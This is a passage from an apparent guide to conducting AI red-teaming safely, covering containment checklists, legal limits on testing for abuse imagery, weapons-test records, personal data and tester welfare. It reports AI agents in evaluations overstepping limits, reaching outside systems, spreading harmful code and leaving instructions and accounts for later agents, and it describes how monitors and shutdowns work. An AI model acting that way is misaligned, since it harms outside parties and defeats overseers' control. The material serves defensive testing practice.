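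The overall rate also depends on how often each model was tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 less often, the overall rate would probably have been lower even if AISI's safeguards were no better.

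Even the 21% doesn't show how Mythos 5 would behave in other settings. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### What one escape in 10,000 runs means

Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 can still add up to a substantial risk, because the company typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Suppose a test has 5,000 independent runs, each with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent will reach an outside system. The chance that all 5,000 stay inside is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one escape. Over ten tests of this size, that chance is more than 99%.

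Runs are "independent" if the result of one doesn't affect the odds for any other. A shared misconfiguration breaks this assumption because every run on the same machines has the same open connection.

Suppose that one test in 100 has an open connection by mistake, and that 1 run in 100 escapes when the connection is open and none escape when it is closed. The average escape rate is still 1 in 10,000 runs. But a test of 5,000 runs now has only about a 1% chance of any escape, and if the connection is open, about 50 runs will escape. The 39% is far too high for a test that is set up correctly and far too low for one that isn't. Somebody about to start a test needs to know whether its connection is open, and they can't learn this from the average rate.

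The real cases look more like the second example. A single wrong name led Opus 4.7 to the same company in four runs, and models from other developers ran in the same faulty environment. In AISI's test, an agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so one run changed the odds for later runs more directly.

This is also why checking the connection is well worth the effort. One check before the test protects all 5,000 runs, whereas making the agent slightly better at noticing real targets only reduces the number of escapes.

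### Realism or disconnection

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may perform worse than it would for an attacker. A developer that trusted the low score could release the model with too little protection. The argument doesn't excuse Irregular's own breach, since that test was supposed to be offline, but it would apply to AISI's.

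*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) takes the opposite starting point. The signatories want everyone who develops, deploys or tests models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately and to "initially default to airgapping" (disconnecting the models from the internet). They warn that without changes, future incidents will be far more damaging. One copy of the letter has 420 signatures, and Infocom later counted 499. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

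The letter calls for an international body to set standards for tests that need wider access and to record containment failures. It doesn't ask for permanent disconnection. The signatories also say that better containment alone won't be enough, and ask for more research on making models behave predictably.

Both sides accept that some tests will need the internet, but they disagree about what testers should do until there is an agreed safe way to provide it. If a disconnected test underrates a model, the public may suffer after the model's release, whereas a connected test that goes wrong immediately harms a company that has never heard of the test.

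Knowing how much realism is lost would help to settle this, but neither Irregular nor AISI gives a measurement. In principle, a tester could run the same challenge with and without a restricted connection and compare the scores. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, nobody can say how much of a model's ability disconnection hides.

Testers can also keep some of the realism without a live connection. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but staff could have copied common tools onto the range beforehand. Testers could also build dummy websites and email accounts. These substitutes work less well if the test is meant to show whether an agent can find a tool that its testers didn't think of.

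For now, disconnection seems the better default, because testers who want a connection must then explain what it would add. AISI has moved close to this position and says it will require staff to actively justify internet access. Irregular may have gone further in practice, despite its argument. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests and would not restore it until it had a new process for containing them.

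Disconnecting a test from outside systems is harder when the model runs on somebody else's computers. The council's assistant needs a link to the developer's model. That link should carry only text to and from the model, and the assistant's tools should not be able to reach outside systems through it.

### A checklist for containment

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. MeriTalk explains in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* that "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump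 administration's term for AI.

The steps below combine these practices with the lessons that Anthropic, Irregular and AISI drew from their own failures. The first four should be done before the test.

1. Verify the isolation. Somebody should try to reach the internet from the machine that the agent will use, and the attempt should fail. If two organisations share the work, both should see the result, since Anthropic and Irregular each had the wrong idea about the same connection. The agencies advise testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They also recommend attacking the barriers before relying on them, and using AI for this only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. The council's version is short: from the test copy, try to open the live website and to email an outside address.

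2. Recheck every fictional name. Irregular now recommends doing this before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Internet standards reserve some endings, such as ".test", that nobody can register, and testers should use them for invented websites. They still need to check the name itself, because an agent that can't reach the ".test" address may try the same name with ".com".

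3. State the scope to the model. The agencies recommend instructions that clearly identify the task and its limits. The instructions should list what the agent may attack, explain what it may use the internet for (if it has access), and tell it to stop if it finds anything else. Testers shouldn't tell an agent that it is offline unless they have just checked. Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, but this is a judgement made afterwards, and AISI's agents went out of bounds although they had a list of targets.

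4. Allow only listed connections. The agencies advise using a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a gateway that somebody monitors. A list of addresses may still be too generous. AISI's agents did much of their damage on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which is also an obvious place to download tools. The gateway should let an agent fetch a file from such a site without letting it open an account, post a message or upload anything. The agencies also recommend using fresh machines for each test and limiting contact between agents, which would make it harder for one agent to leave help for the next.

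5. Monitor the test live. As the National Law Review summarises the practices, testers should watch the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network, and should make sure that agents can't interfere with the monitoring. They can also plant "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something it should never have reached. For the council, a canary could be a dummy record in a folder that the assistant has no permission to open.

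6. Stop the test automatically when an alarm goes off. The practices call for shutting down the affected run, pausing similar agents and cancelling any credentials that the agent obtained. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the shutdown policy should also cover a failure of the monitoring itself. AISI's hour was quick for people, but Mythos 5's harmful code reached 15 systems in about the same time. Testers should rehearse the stop too. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents can no longer use any system after an order to stop, including when they work as a team. They should save the logs before they wipe any machines.

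7. Restart only after checks. Testers should rebuild the environment from clean copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, permitted connections and shutdown all work. They should then replay the incident to see whether the new barriers would have caught it. Senior leaders should approve the restart and record the risk that remains. Without the replay, a team may fix the fault that it noticed and leave the one that mattered.

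The agencies' definition of an incident is too narrow to serve as a stop condition. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If an attacker caused the action, they count it as instructed. So if a hidden instruction made the council's assistant email a claimant's details to a stranger, that would not primarily be a control incident, even though the harm to the claimant would be the same. The council's stop rule for messages that reach outside systems applies whether or not an attacker caused the message.

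The Mitiga co-founder makes a related complaint in TechRadar that the layers organisations should monitor under the practices don't include accounts and access tokens, which an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The complaint seems fair, though a company that sells security services has an interest in finding gaps. A tester can close this gap with little effort by giving each agent its own account, with few permissions and an early expiry date, and keeping the records where the agent can't change them.

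### What was still unproven by December 2026

The practices were less than two months old at the start of December, and they are based on experience with older kinds of security work and on the lessons of that summer. None of the accounts here compares tests that followed such a list with tests that didn't. The case for the simplest steps is still strong, because an open connection that nobody knew about was a direct cause of the Irregular breaches. There is much less evidence for other steps, such as wording the scope more clearly.

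The agencies had also left some difficult topics for future work, including a scale for the severity of incidents and the use of AI to attack the defences of critical systems. According to MeriTalk, NIST was still planning to revise its main guidance on incident response and to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI. Participants in a workshop that informed those plans warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

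Nobody had established when an agent will stop by itself, either. Anthropic had one encouraging case from an unreleased model, and AISI's early results on what its agents had understood were mixed. Both organisations said they wanted METR to review their incidents independently. Researchers could usefully test several models inside a truly closed network, giving each the same evidence that a target is real and recording how many stop and how soon.

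The largest doubt is whether existing safeguards will be enough for stronger models. Irregular believes that using them better could prevent most incidents of this kind today, but that this may change. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, another company that tests models before release, told Semafor that a tester can follow every best practice and still suspect that "you probably need new best practices".

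## Testing for dangerous and illegal content

Containment keeps a test away from other people's computers, but some tests can do harm or break the law even when contained. The most direct way to prove that a system will produce forbidden material is to make it produce some, which leaves that material on the tester's screen, in her logs and probably in a backup.

The limits on testing depend on the material. Making even one child sexual abuse image can be a crime. The main danger of weapons instructions is that they reach someone who would use them. Most people would do no harm with a real person's address, but a violent former partner might.

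### Why good intent may not protect a tester

UK law has an offence for each ordinary step of red-teaming for child sexual abuse material: making the image, keeping it as evidence and sending it to somebody who can fix the fault. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that these offences also cover AI-generated images.

Suppose a tester checks an image generator's new filter by typing a request it should refuse, but the filter fails and an illegal image appears. In England and Wales, someone accused of possessing or showing such an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but there is no equally general defence for making one. The exceptions are narrow and mainly cover the intelligence agencies and people investigating crime. Ofcom had no exception until the *Online Safety Act 2023* added one.

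A company could argue that its tests help prevent crime, but it would be taking a serious risk. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law either blocks companies from testing for this material or exposes them to significant legal risk, so they can't verify that their safeguards work. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and helps get them removed, raises the same problem in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) for testers who inadvertently produce an illegal image.

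Offenders don't have this problem. According to the government's factsheet, the foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. That implies only 13 the year before, so the percentage isn't very informative, but the number of videos is alarming in itself.

### The UK's authorised testers

In November 2025, the government proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill to provide a defence for authorised testers. The bill became law in April 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) came into force on 29 June and lets ministers create the defence through regulations.

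However, section 111 protects a tester only after ministers have written the regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and the Home Secretary or another secretary of state has then authorised the tester. No regulations seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so a company that relies on the new defence and starts testing could still be committing a crime. It should ask to see the regulations and its own written authorisation first.

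The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government has said that developers and child-protection charities could become testers. It also plans to set up a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

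The scheme could cover more than child abuse images. Section 112 lists the offences to which a defence could apply, including possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. A tester checking whether an image generator will create a fake intimate image of a real woman could therefore apply for legal protection, though this would not make the test fair to her.

The list omits the new offence of making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images, which also took effect on 29 June. A red team that retrains a model to see how easily it becomes such a tool would need another defence, such as proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who hadn't consented. The list also omits two pornography offences that, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), took effect on 6 November and cover realistic AI images. People accused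 of those offences can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but it is too early to know whether a court would accept red-teaming as one. Ministers can add offences to the list.

There is a good case for authorising testers individually. Otherwise, as with any safe harbour, offenders could pose as testers, and a careless tester could leak the images. But individual approval may be slow, and small firms and independent researchers may struggle to get it. The scheme also permits testing without requiring it, so a developer that would rather not know the results can choose not to test. Some campaigners said in 2025 that more needed to be done, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

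### The position in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to possess or distribute child sexual abuse images. Its definition includes computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer couldn't distinguish from real ones, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. The main statute has no exception for people testing AI.

US federal law has a narrow defence to possession of child sexual abuse images for someone who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This might help a tester who gets one image by accident, but a test programme can't rely on it. An automated attack that sends 1,000 prompts and succeeds with 1% of them would leave the team with 10 images. Online services must also report apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they learn of them.

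The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which US senators introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images. That would be useful, but it wouldn't let anyone attack a finished model to see what it produces. A British authorisation wouldn't give a tester in California legal protection, so a team that works in both countries needs legal advice on both.

### Lawful substitutes

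Testers without an authorisation can test related, lawful abilities separately. They can check whether an image generator produces pornography of adults and whether it can draw children in ordinary scenes. If it does both, the developer should assume that it might be able to combine them, though the results don't prove that it can or that its filters would fail to stop it. A model that can't do one of them isn't proven safe either, since an offender may be able to retrain it.

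A developer can also check its training data against lists of known abuse images. A program converts each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have identified, so nobody needs to look at the pictures. UK border officers will use a similar check on travellers' devices. The government's factsheet says the scan takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer without showing the image, but it can't detect material that isn't yet on the list.

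Scanning training data has the same limitation, and another: a model trained without a single abuse image may still be able to generate one by combining what it learned from lawful pictures. A clean scan is therefore good evidence that the developer removed known images, but weak evidence about what the model can generate.

Another substitute is to test the filter with the image generator disconnected. Testers send requests to the filter and record which ones it would have passed on. No image can result, and testers learn whether the filter works. The test doesn't show what the generator would have drawn, or whether a second filter would have caught it. Testers should still get legal advice on the wording of the requests, because some written material is illegal too.

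In December 2025, AISI and Thorn, a child-protection charity, published recommended practice on preventing this material. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that an MP asked ministers whether they would make it mandatory. It is sensible for most developers to use all the lawful substitutes and leave direct testing to an authorised body once one exists.

### Biological and chemical weapons

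Weapons testing has a different difficulty because its records can be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. The more convincingly a test proves that a model can help make a weapon, the more hazardous the test's records become.

Graders can create some of the hazard themselves by correcting a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a plausible but faulty answer to a question about a dangerous substance, and an expert grader notices the mistake and writes in the correction. The graded answer is now more dangerous than anything the model produced. Graders should therefore record a score and a general reason, such as "wrong at an important step", and leave out the correction.

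The questions can be hazardous as well. A well-designed set concentrates on the steps where amateurs usually fail, so a would-be attacker could use it to decide what to study. A hundred individually harmless answers may also add up to something useful to an attacker. For both reasons, the organisation should restrict access to the whole collection, even if it wouldn't worry about any one page on its own.

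Testing for dangerous content needs experts to judge the answers, because a layperson can't tell a working method from confident nonsense. These experts should have passed background checks, and they should see only the part they have to mark. The head of a product team may need to know that the model gave serious help on 3 questions out of 50, but she doesn't need to read the three answers. Nobody should paste the model's answers into an ordinary chatbot for a second opinion, or let an outside AI service score them unless its operator has agreed to protect them.

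Testers also need to know when to stop. If the aim is to find out whether a filter works, the first sentence of a compliant answer may be enough. The tester then has no reason to ask for the rest, let alone ask the model to correct its mistakes.

The council can avoid all this because it only needs to check briefly that its assistant still refuses. Its testers can end the conversation if the assistant starts to comply, and the council can ask the developer for a summary of what the developer's specialists found.

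### A trial with a stand-in task

A stand-in task is a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. The largest public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work.

Models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner would ask the right questions or could do the practical work the answers described. The few earlier studies of such work were short or had no more than about ten participants.

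Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use language models or to rely on the internet without them. All participants attempted the same laboratory tasks, which together represented the work of producing a virus. The trial did not require anyone to make a weapon or to get instructions for one from a model.

Hong and colleagues also protected the result by registering the trial in advance and using independent judges. They fixed their statistical plan before learning which participants had been in which group, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most exciting answer.

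| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

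The main result is weaker than it looks because only about four people in one group and five in the other finished. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks, but it can't rule out that they doubled a small chance of success.

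The trial also leaves open the most urgent question, which is how much help current models would give. The models it tested were more than a year old by late 2026, and no comparable public trial seems to have used newer ones. People may also have become better at using models since then. The participants were novices, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, or a well-funded team.

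If the real task has an obstacle that the harmless stand-in task lacks, such as getting hold of a controlled material, the trial could make a weapon look easier to make than it is. The trial would understate the risk if the model helped more with the dangerous part than with the stand-in, which might also happen. Making the stand-in more realistic reduces both errors but teaches participants more of the dangerous skill. A biosecurity specialist outside the research team should decide how much realism is worth that risk.

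A developer deciding whether to release a model shouldn't rely on written tests or practical trials alone. In 2025, written tests would have led it to overestimate how much the models helped beginners in the laboratory. But a practical trial takes months, and by the time the results appear, the developer may be selling a different model. Repeating the same tasks with each major generation of models would help, even with fewer people, because the results would be comparable.

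### Personal data

Personal data is the easiest of the three to replace with something harmless, as the council has done with its 40 invented claimants.

Invented details can match those of real people or companies. If a council officer makes up a mobile number, it may belong to a stranger, just as Irregular's invented company turned out to share its name with a real one. The council could use the telephone numbers that Ofcom sets aside for television and radio drama. It should also avoid creating fictional claimants by changing a few details in real files, because a neighbour might still recognise a woman with five children and a rare illness.

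Testers can use invented records to check whether the assistant leaks what is in the case system, but not whether the model memorised real people's details from its training text. Planted markers can help with the second check. For example, if the council wants to train a model on old letters to claimants, it can add an invented letter containing a random eight-digit reference number, then prompt the trained model with the letter's opening words. There are 100 million possible numbers, so if the model supplies the right one, it has almost certainly memorised it.

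If the model doesn't supply the number, the council has learned less, because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and a real claimant's details may appear in dozens of letters. The council should therefore plant some markers once and others 10 or 50 times. It must do this before training, so the method doesn't work on a finished model.

Sometimes a real person's information will appear anyway. Under the council's rules, the tester must then stop and phone Alan Whitcombe, the data protection officer. She may want to repeat the prompt to see what else comes out, or look the person up online, but either would make the intrusion worse. She should write down the time, the account, the prompt and the kind of information, such as "a home address", but not the address itself. She shouldn't post a screenshot in the team's chat.

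Whitcombe then has to find out whether the information is real, because language models also invent plausible addresses. He can compare it with records the council already holds lawfully. If it matches a case file, someone has probably connected the test copy to live data, and testing can't restart until that is fixed. If it matches no council record, it may have come from the model's training data, which only the developer can investigate. An invented address can also cause harm if the assistant sends angry callers to somebody else's home.

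### A decision sequence

A team should answer four questions in writing before it tests for any of this material. The order matters because a team that starts by planning secure storage may never ask whether it can legally possess the material.

1. Is the output lawful to create? The answer has to cover every country where the testers and their computers are. If it is no, the team needs an authorisation from the government, and neither the client's consent nor a company's safe harbour will do instead. If nobody is sure, the test waits for a lawyer.

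2. Is a substitute informative enough? This depends on the decision that the test will inform. Suppose a firm wants to put an image generator into a homework app for children. If the generator produces adult pornography, the firm won't launch it anyway, so it has no need to test for anything worse. The team should try the real material only if it is lawful to create and the result could change the decision in a way that no substitute could.

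3. Who may see it? The team should name these people before the test, and say which of them may read the full output and which will get only a score. It should count the less obvious readers as well, such as the contractor who runs the backups and the company whose AI model marks the answers. People who look at distressing material also need protection for their own sake.

4. When must the team destroy or report it? For weapons answers, the team can keep the full text under lock until a retest shows that the repair worked, then destroy it and keep the scores. For personal data, the clock starts at once, because UK law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. For a suspected child abuse image, the tester should stop, leave the machine alone, and make no copies, even as evidence. The organisation should call its lawyer and the police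 that day, and ask them before it deletes anything, since keeping the image may be an offence and deleting it may destroy evidence.

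## Protecting testers and people who did not agree to take part

The council has set aside 42 hours to test whether its assistant will abuse claimants. Testers will have to spend those hours provoking and reading insults, which claimants themselves can recognise best. Legal permission and secure storage won't stop claimants who do this work from being distressed by what they read.

### How testing can injure testers

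Repeated exposure to disturbing material is the best-documented risk, although most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who review what people post online. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors, then studied 45 moderators, data labellers and technical-support workers in the United States. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. Clinical interviewers also rated the American moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the other workers'. The American sample was small, and people who take moderating jobs may differ from those who don't.

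Red-teamers read material similar to what moderators read, but often for fewer hours, so moderators' rates of illness can't simply be applied to them. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or red-team content. The nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on this work, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40.

Red-teamers also have to play the abuser's part, which may mean writing the kind of racist post that a moderator looks for. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then brought that language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for this kind of distress, which comes from doing, or failing to prevent, something that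 violates one's own moral code.

A third risk arises when testers draw on their own experience of harm. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans with ties to regional universities. Students and graduates of these universities are stereotyped as inferior to those from prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that stereotype. One, a private tutor, had it play a parent from a highly competitive neighbourhood disparaging a tutor from a regional university. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful.

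Participants' distress rose sharply over the session, and by the end they thought others saw their group less favourably. Their individual self-esteem didn't measurably change. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support, though none reported lasting distress afterwards. In interviews, participants also described a sense of purpose in protecting people like themselves. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the distress could have come simply from doing a difficult task for 45 minutes. But this is one of the few studies to measure red-teamers directly, and it gives the council good reason to be careful with its claimants.

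### Two essays and one set of data

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that red-teaming is a job as well as a technique, so people should ask who does it and on what terms. They fear a repeat of content moderation, in which companies moved the work to contractors and were slow to deal with the psychological damage. Employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and non-disclosure agreements can stop people from complaining. They say the essay isn't based on a particular empirical study.

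In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a position paper with no new data, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) propose ways to protect testers' mental health. They argue by analogy with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators. These analogies suggest things to try, but they can't show that a routine that helps an actor after months in a role will help a tester who has typed insults for an hour.

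Both papers rely on Zhang and colleagues for much of what they say about red-teamers, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it comes from nine red-teamers in a survey and seven in interviews. The survey is also less alarming than the interviews, since nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. When Zhang and colleagues later held workshops to check their findings, moral injury was among the problems participants were least likely to recognise, though only one participant described their role as testing AI.

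Pendse and colleagues also cite a survey in which 93.1% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a survey of one company's moderators with an 80% response rate, reports that between 25% and 33% had distress in that range. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their red-teaming. Red-teaming clearly harms some of the people who do it, but nobody knows what share.

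### Protections from recruitment to follow-up

Informed consent has to be specific and come before the first prompt. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), crowdworkers often get little or no warning of disturbing content. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, warned of offensive material in their advertisement, explained the risks again before each session and asked people to confirm their consent. They also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and gave them details of counselling services.

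The council could tell its testers, "You will try to make the assistant insult you for claiming benefits, and it may do so." If it wants to screen them for trauma, an outside counsellor should do it and pass on only a yes or no, because the council should not hold claimants' psychiatric histories. None of these studies tests whether a better warning reduces harm, but people are entitled to one anyway.

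**The right to refuse topics** is also only a recommendation, and it means little if testers lose money or favour by refusing. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, and one person stopped ten minutes before the end. Some testers may find it harder to refuse than others. Ren and colleagues concluded that work with harmful content falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. One woman told them that a presentation on detecting pornography felt more normal when a female colleague gave it, a preference that could leave women with all the work on pornography. They interviewed only two women, so this is a warning sign rather than a measured pattern. The council's testers should be able to rule out topics privately, without giving a reason, before anyone assigns the work.

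Pendse and colleagues suggest **rotation**, an idea they take from advice to vary social workers' caseloads. They also suggest "de-roling", a routine that actors use to leave a character behind. A red-teamer might use a separate account for attacks, then close it and talk to colleagues about how the session felt. Prepared prompts may also help. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that not having invented the prompts was reassuring. None of these methods has been properly tested in red-teaming. Rotation also exposes more people to the material, so it suits insults better than content that hardly anyone should see.

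Related work gives some support for **limits on exposure**. In the survey of one company's moderators, those who saw distressing content daily had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. Zhang and colleagues found that people with longer hours slept worse. These are correlations, so they don't prove that shorter hours would help. Gauthier and colleagues found that workplace culture and ways of coping mattered as well as the amount of exposure.

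Testers' wishes are a poor guide to how long sessions should last. Fourteen of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short, although distress had risen across the group. The council could divide its 42 hours into 56 sessions of 45 minutes, with each of eight testers doing seven sessions and no more than one a day. A rough limit is better than none, though no study supports this exact one.

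Experiments have had mixed results on whether altering disturbing images reduces distress. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), a study of 107 people, partial blurring reduced negative feelings by about 26%. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* reports that participants, who weren't professional moderators, felt similar distress whether or not they chose to blur images or turn them grey. Testers should have the option to alter images in these ways, but this doesn't justify scheduling longer hours.

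Counselling and resilience training have been studied more, though not conclusively. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators through a training programme without a control group, on the grounds that withholding support would be unethical. That is a good reason not to leave some people without support, but a study could still compare two kinds of support, which would help employers decide which one to buy.

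Pendse and colleagues describe a study in which moderators had less distress if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available. Those who used the services did not have less distress, perhaps because the most distressed people were the most likely to use them. Others avoid the services because they fear that a counsellor will report to their employer. All of Zhang and colleagues' survey respondents had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it, and one interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors". The council should hire an independent counsellor, open the service to contractors and claimants, and receive no information about who used it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that even if nobody visits the therapist, organisers can't conclude that an event was safe.

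**Fair pay** doesn't need evidence from a clinical trial to justify it, because the work is skilled and unpleasant. The fee should cover training, breaks and the final conversation as well as time spent attacking. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour, while OpenAI's specialists apparently got about $100. The council has an extra problem because a claimant's earnings can reduce the benefits she gets from the same department that pays her fee. It should work out the effect for each tester before she accepts, since she could lose much of the fee.

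**Follow-up** is easy to forget. Kim and colleagues gave participants contact details for free counselling for a week, which may be too short if somebody feels worse later. The council could phone each tester after a week and again after a month. It should also tell testers which faults it fixed. Moderators told other researchers they valued knowing their work had helped, but nobody has tested whether knowing this protects red-teamers.

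### The Sora protest

In November 2024, some artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, published a tool that let anyone use it. OpenAI suspended early access about three hours later. In an open letter, the protesters said OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was using them to persuade the public that Sora was good for artists. They objected that hundreds of people were testing for free for a company worth $150 billion, that only a few would have their films screened, and that OpenAI had to approve their videos before they could share them. They also said they weren't against using AI in art.

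OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, that artists had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool, and that it was supporting them with free access, grants and events.

OpenAI's reply answers a charge of forced labour reasonably well, but it leaves out what the company gained. Gillespie and colleagues describe companies compensating outside experts with prestige, credits and job opportunities instead of money, and note that OpenAI had featured red-teaming prominently on Sora's launch page that February. A company can benefit from saying that artists tested its product, even if some of them never filed a report.

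The approval rule is harder to judge. OpenAI had good reason to stop testers from spreading convincing fake videos made with an unreleased tool, but much less reason to stop them from showing that Sora was disappointing. The protesters' method also harmed other people, since other artists lost their access and strangers got a powerful tool without the usual checks.

Much of the dispute arose because one programme combined testing, art and publicity. The council can avoid this by paying its testers under a contract that covers only testing, and asking them separately whether they want to appear in a press release. Declining to appear must not affect a tester's contract.

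### When testing becomes research on people

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, set out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence means limiting harm and weighing it against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The report followed the public exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated.

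Under the US federal rules that grew out of this work, a project generally counts as human-subjects research if it is a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge and it obtains information about living people by interacting with them or using their identifiable private data. This applies even if the project is called a test. The council's exercise probably falls outside that definition, because it informs one decision about one product. But if a university partner measures the testers' distress before and after each session for a paper about red-teaming, the testers are research subjects as well as workers. Kim and colleagues got approval from their university's review board before doing this kind of study.

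NIST's Research Protections Office reviewed the three parts of the ARIA pilot (model testing, red-teaming and field testing) as separate protocols, according to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*. Separate reviews make sense because someone trying to break a meal planner faces different risks from someone relying on it to plan meals. The essay adds that NIST's reviews don't mean every organisation's red-teaming is human-subjects research.

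A test can fall outside the legal definition and still hurt people. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to computing research and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. It asks researchers to consider everyone their work might harm, because an experiment on a network can easily affect people the researchers never meet.

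Two university experiments show how this can go wrong. Both involved deceiving people to expose a weakness, as a red team might, though neither was an AI red-team exercise.

### Flawed patches for Linux

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few deliberately flawed patches to the developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. They wanted to know whether reviewers would notice hidden security holes.

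The researchers argued that the weakness was real and that warning reviewers would have put them on alert. They said they stepped in before anyone could merge a bad patch, and supplied a correct one. They hadn't sought ethics approval at the outset because they didn't consider the work research on people. When they later asked the university's review board, it agreed.

The reviewers disagreed, because they had spent time on fake contributions without agreeing to and could no longer trust real ones from the same university. In April 2021, the research group sent more patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, took them for another experiment and banned the university from contributing. He wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on". The group denied that the new patches were an experiment. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier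 patches and found that most were fine. A review by the Linux Foundation's advisory board found that none of the deliberately flawed patches had got into Linux. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

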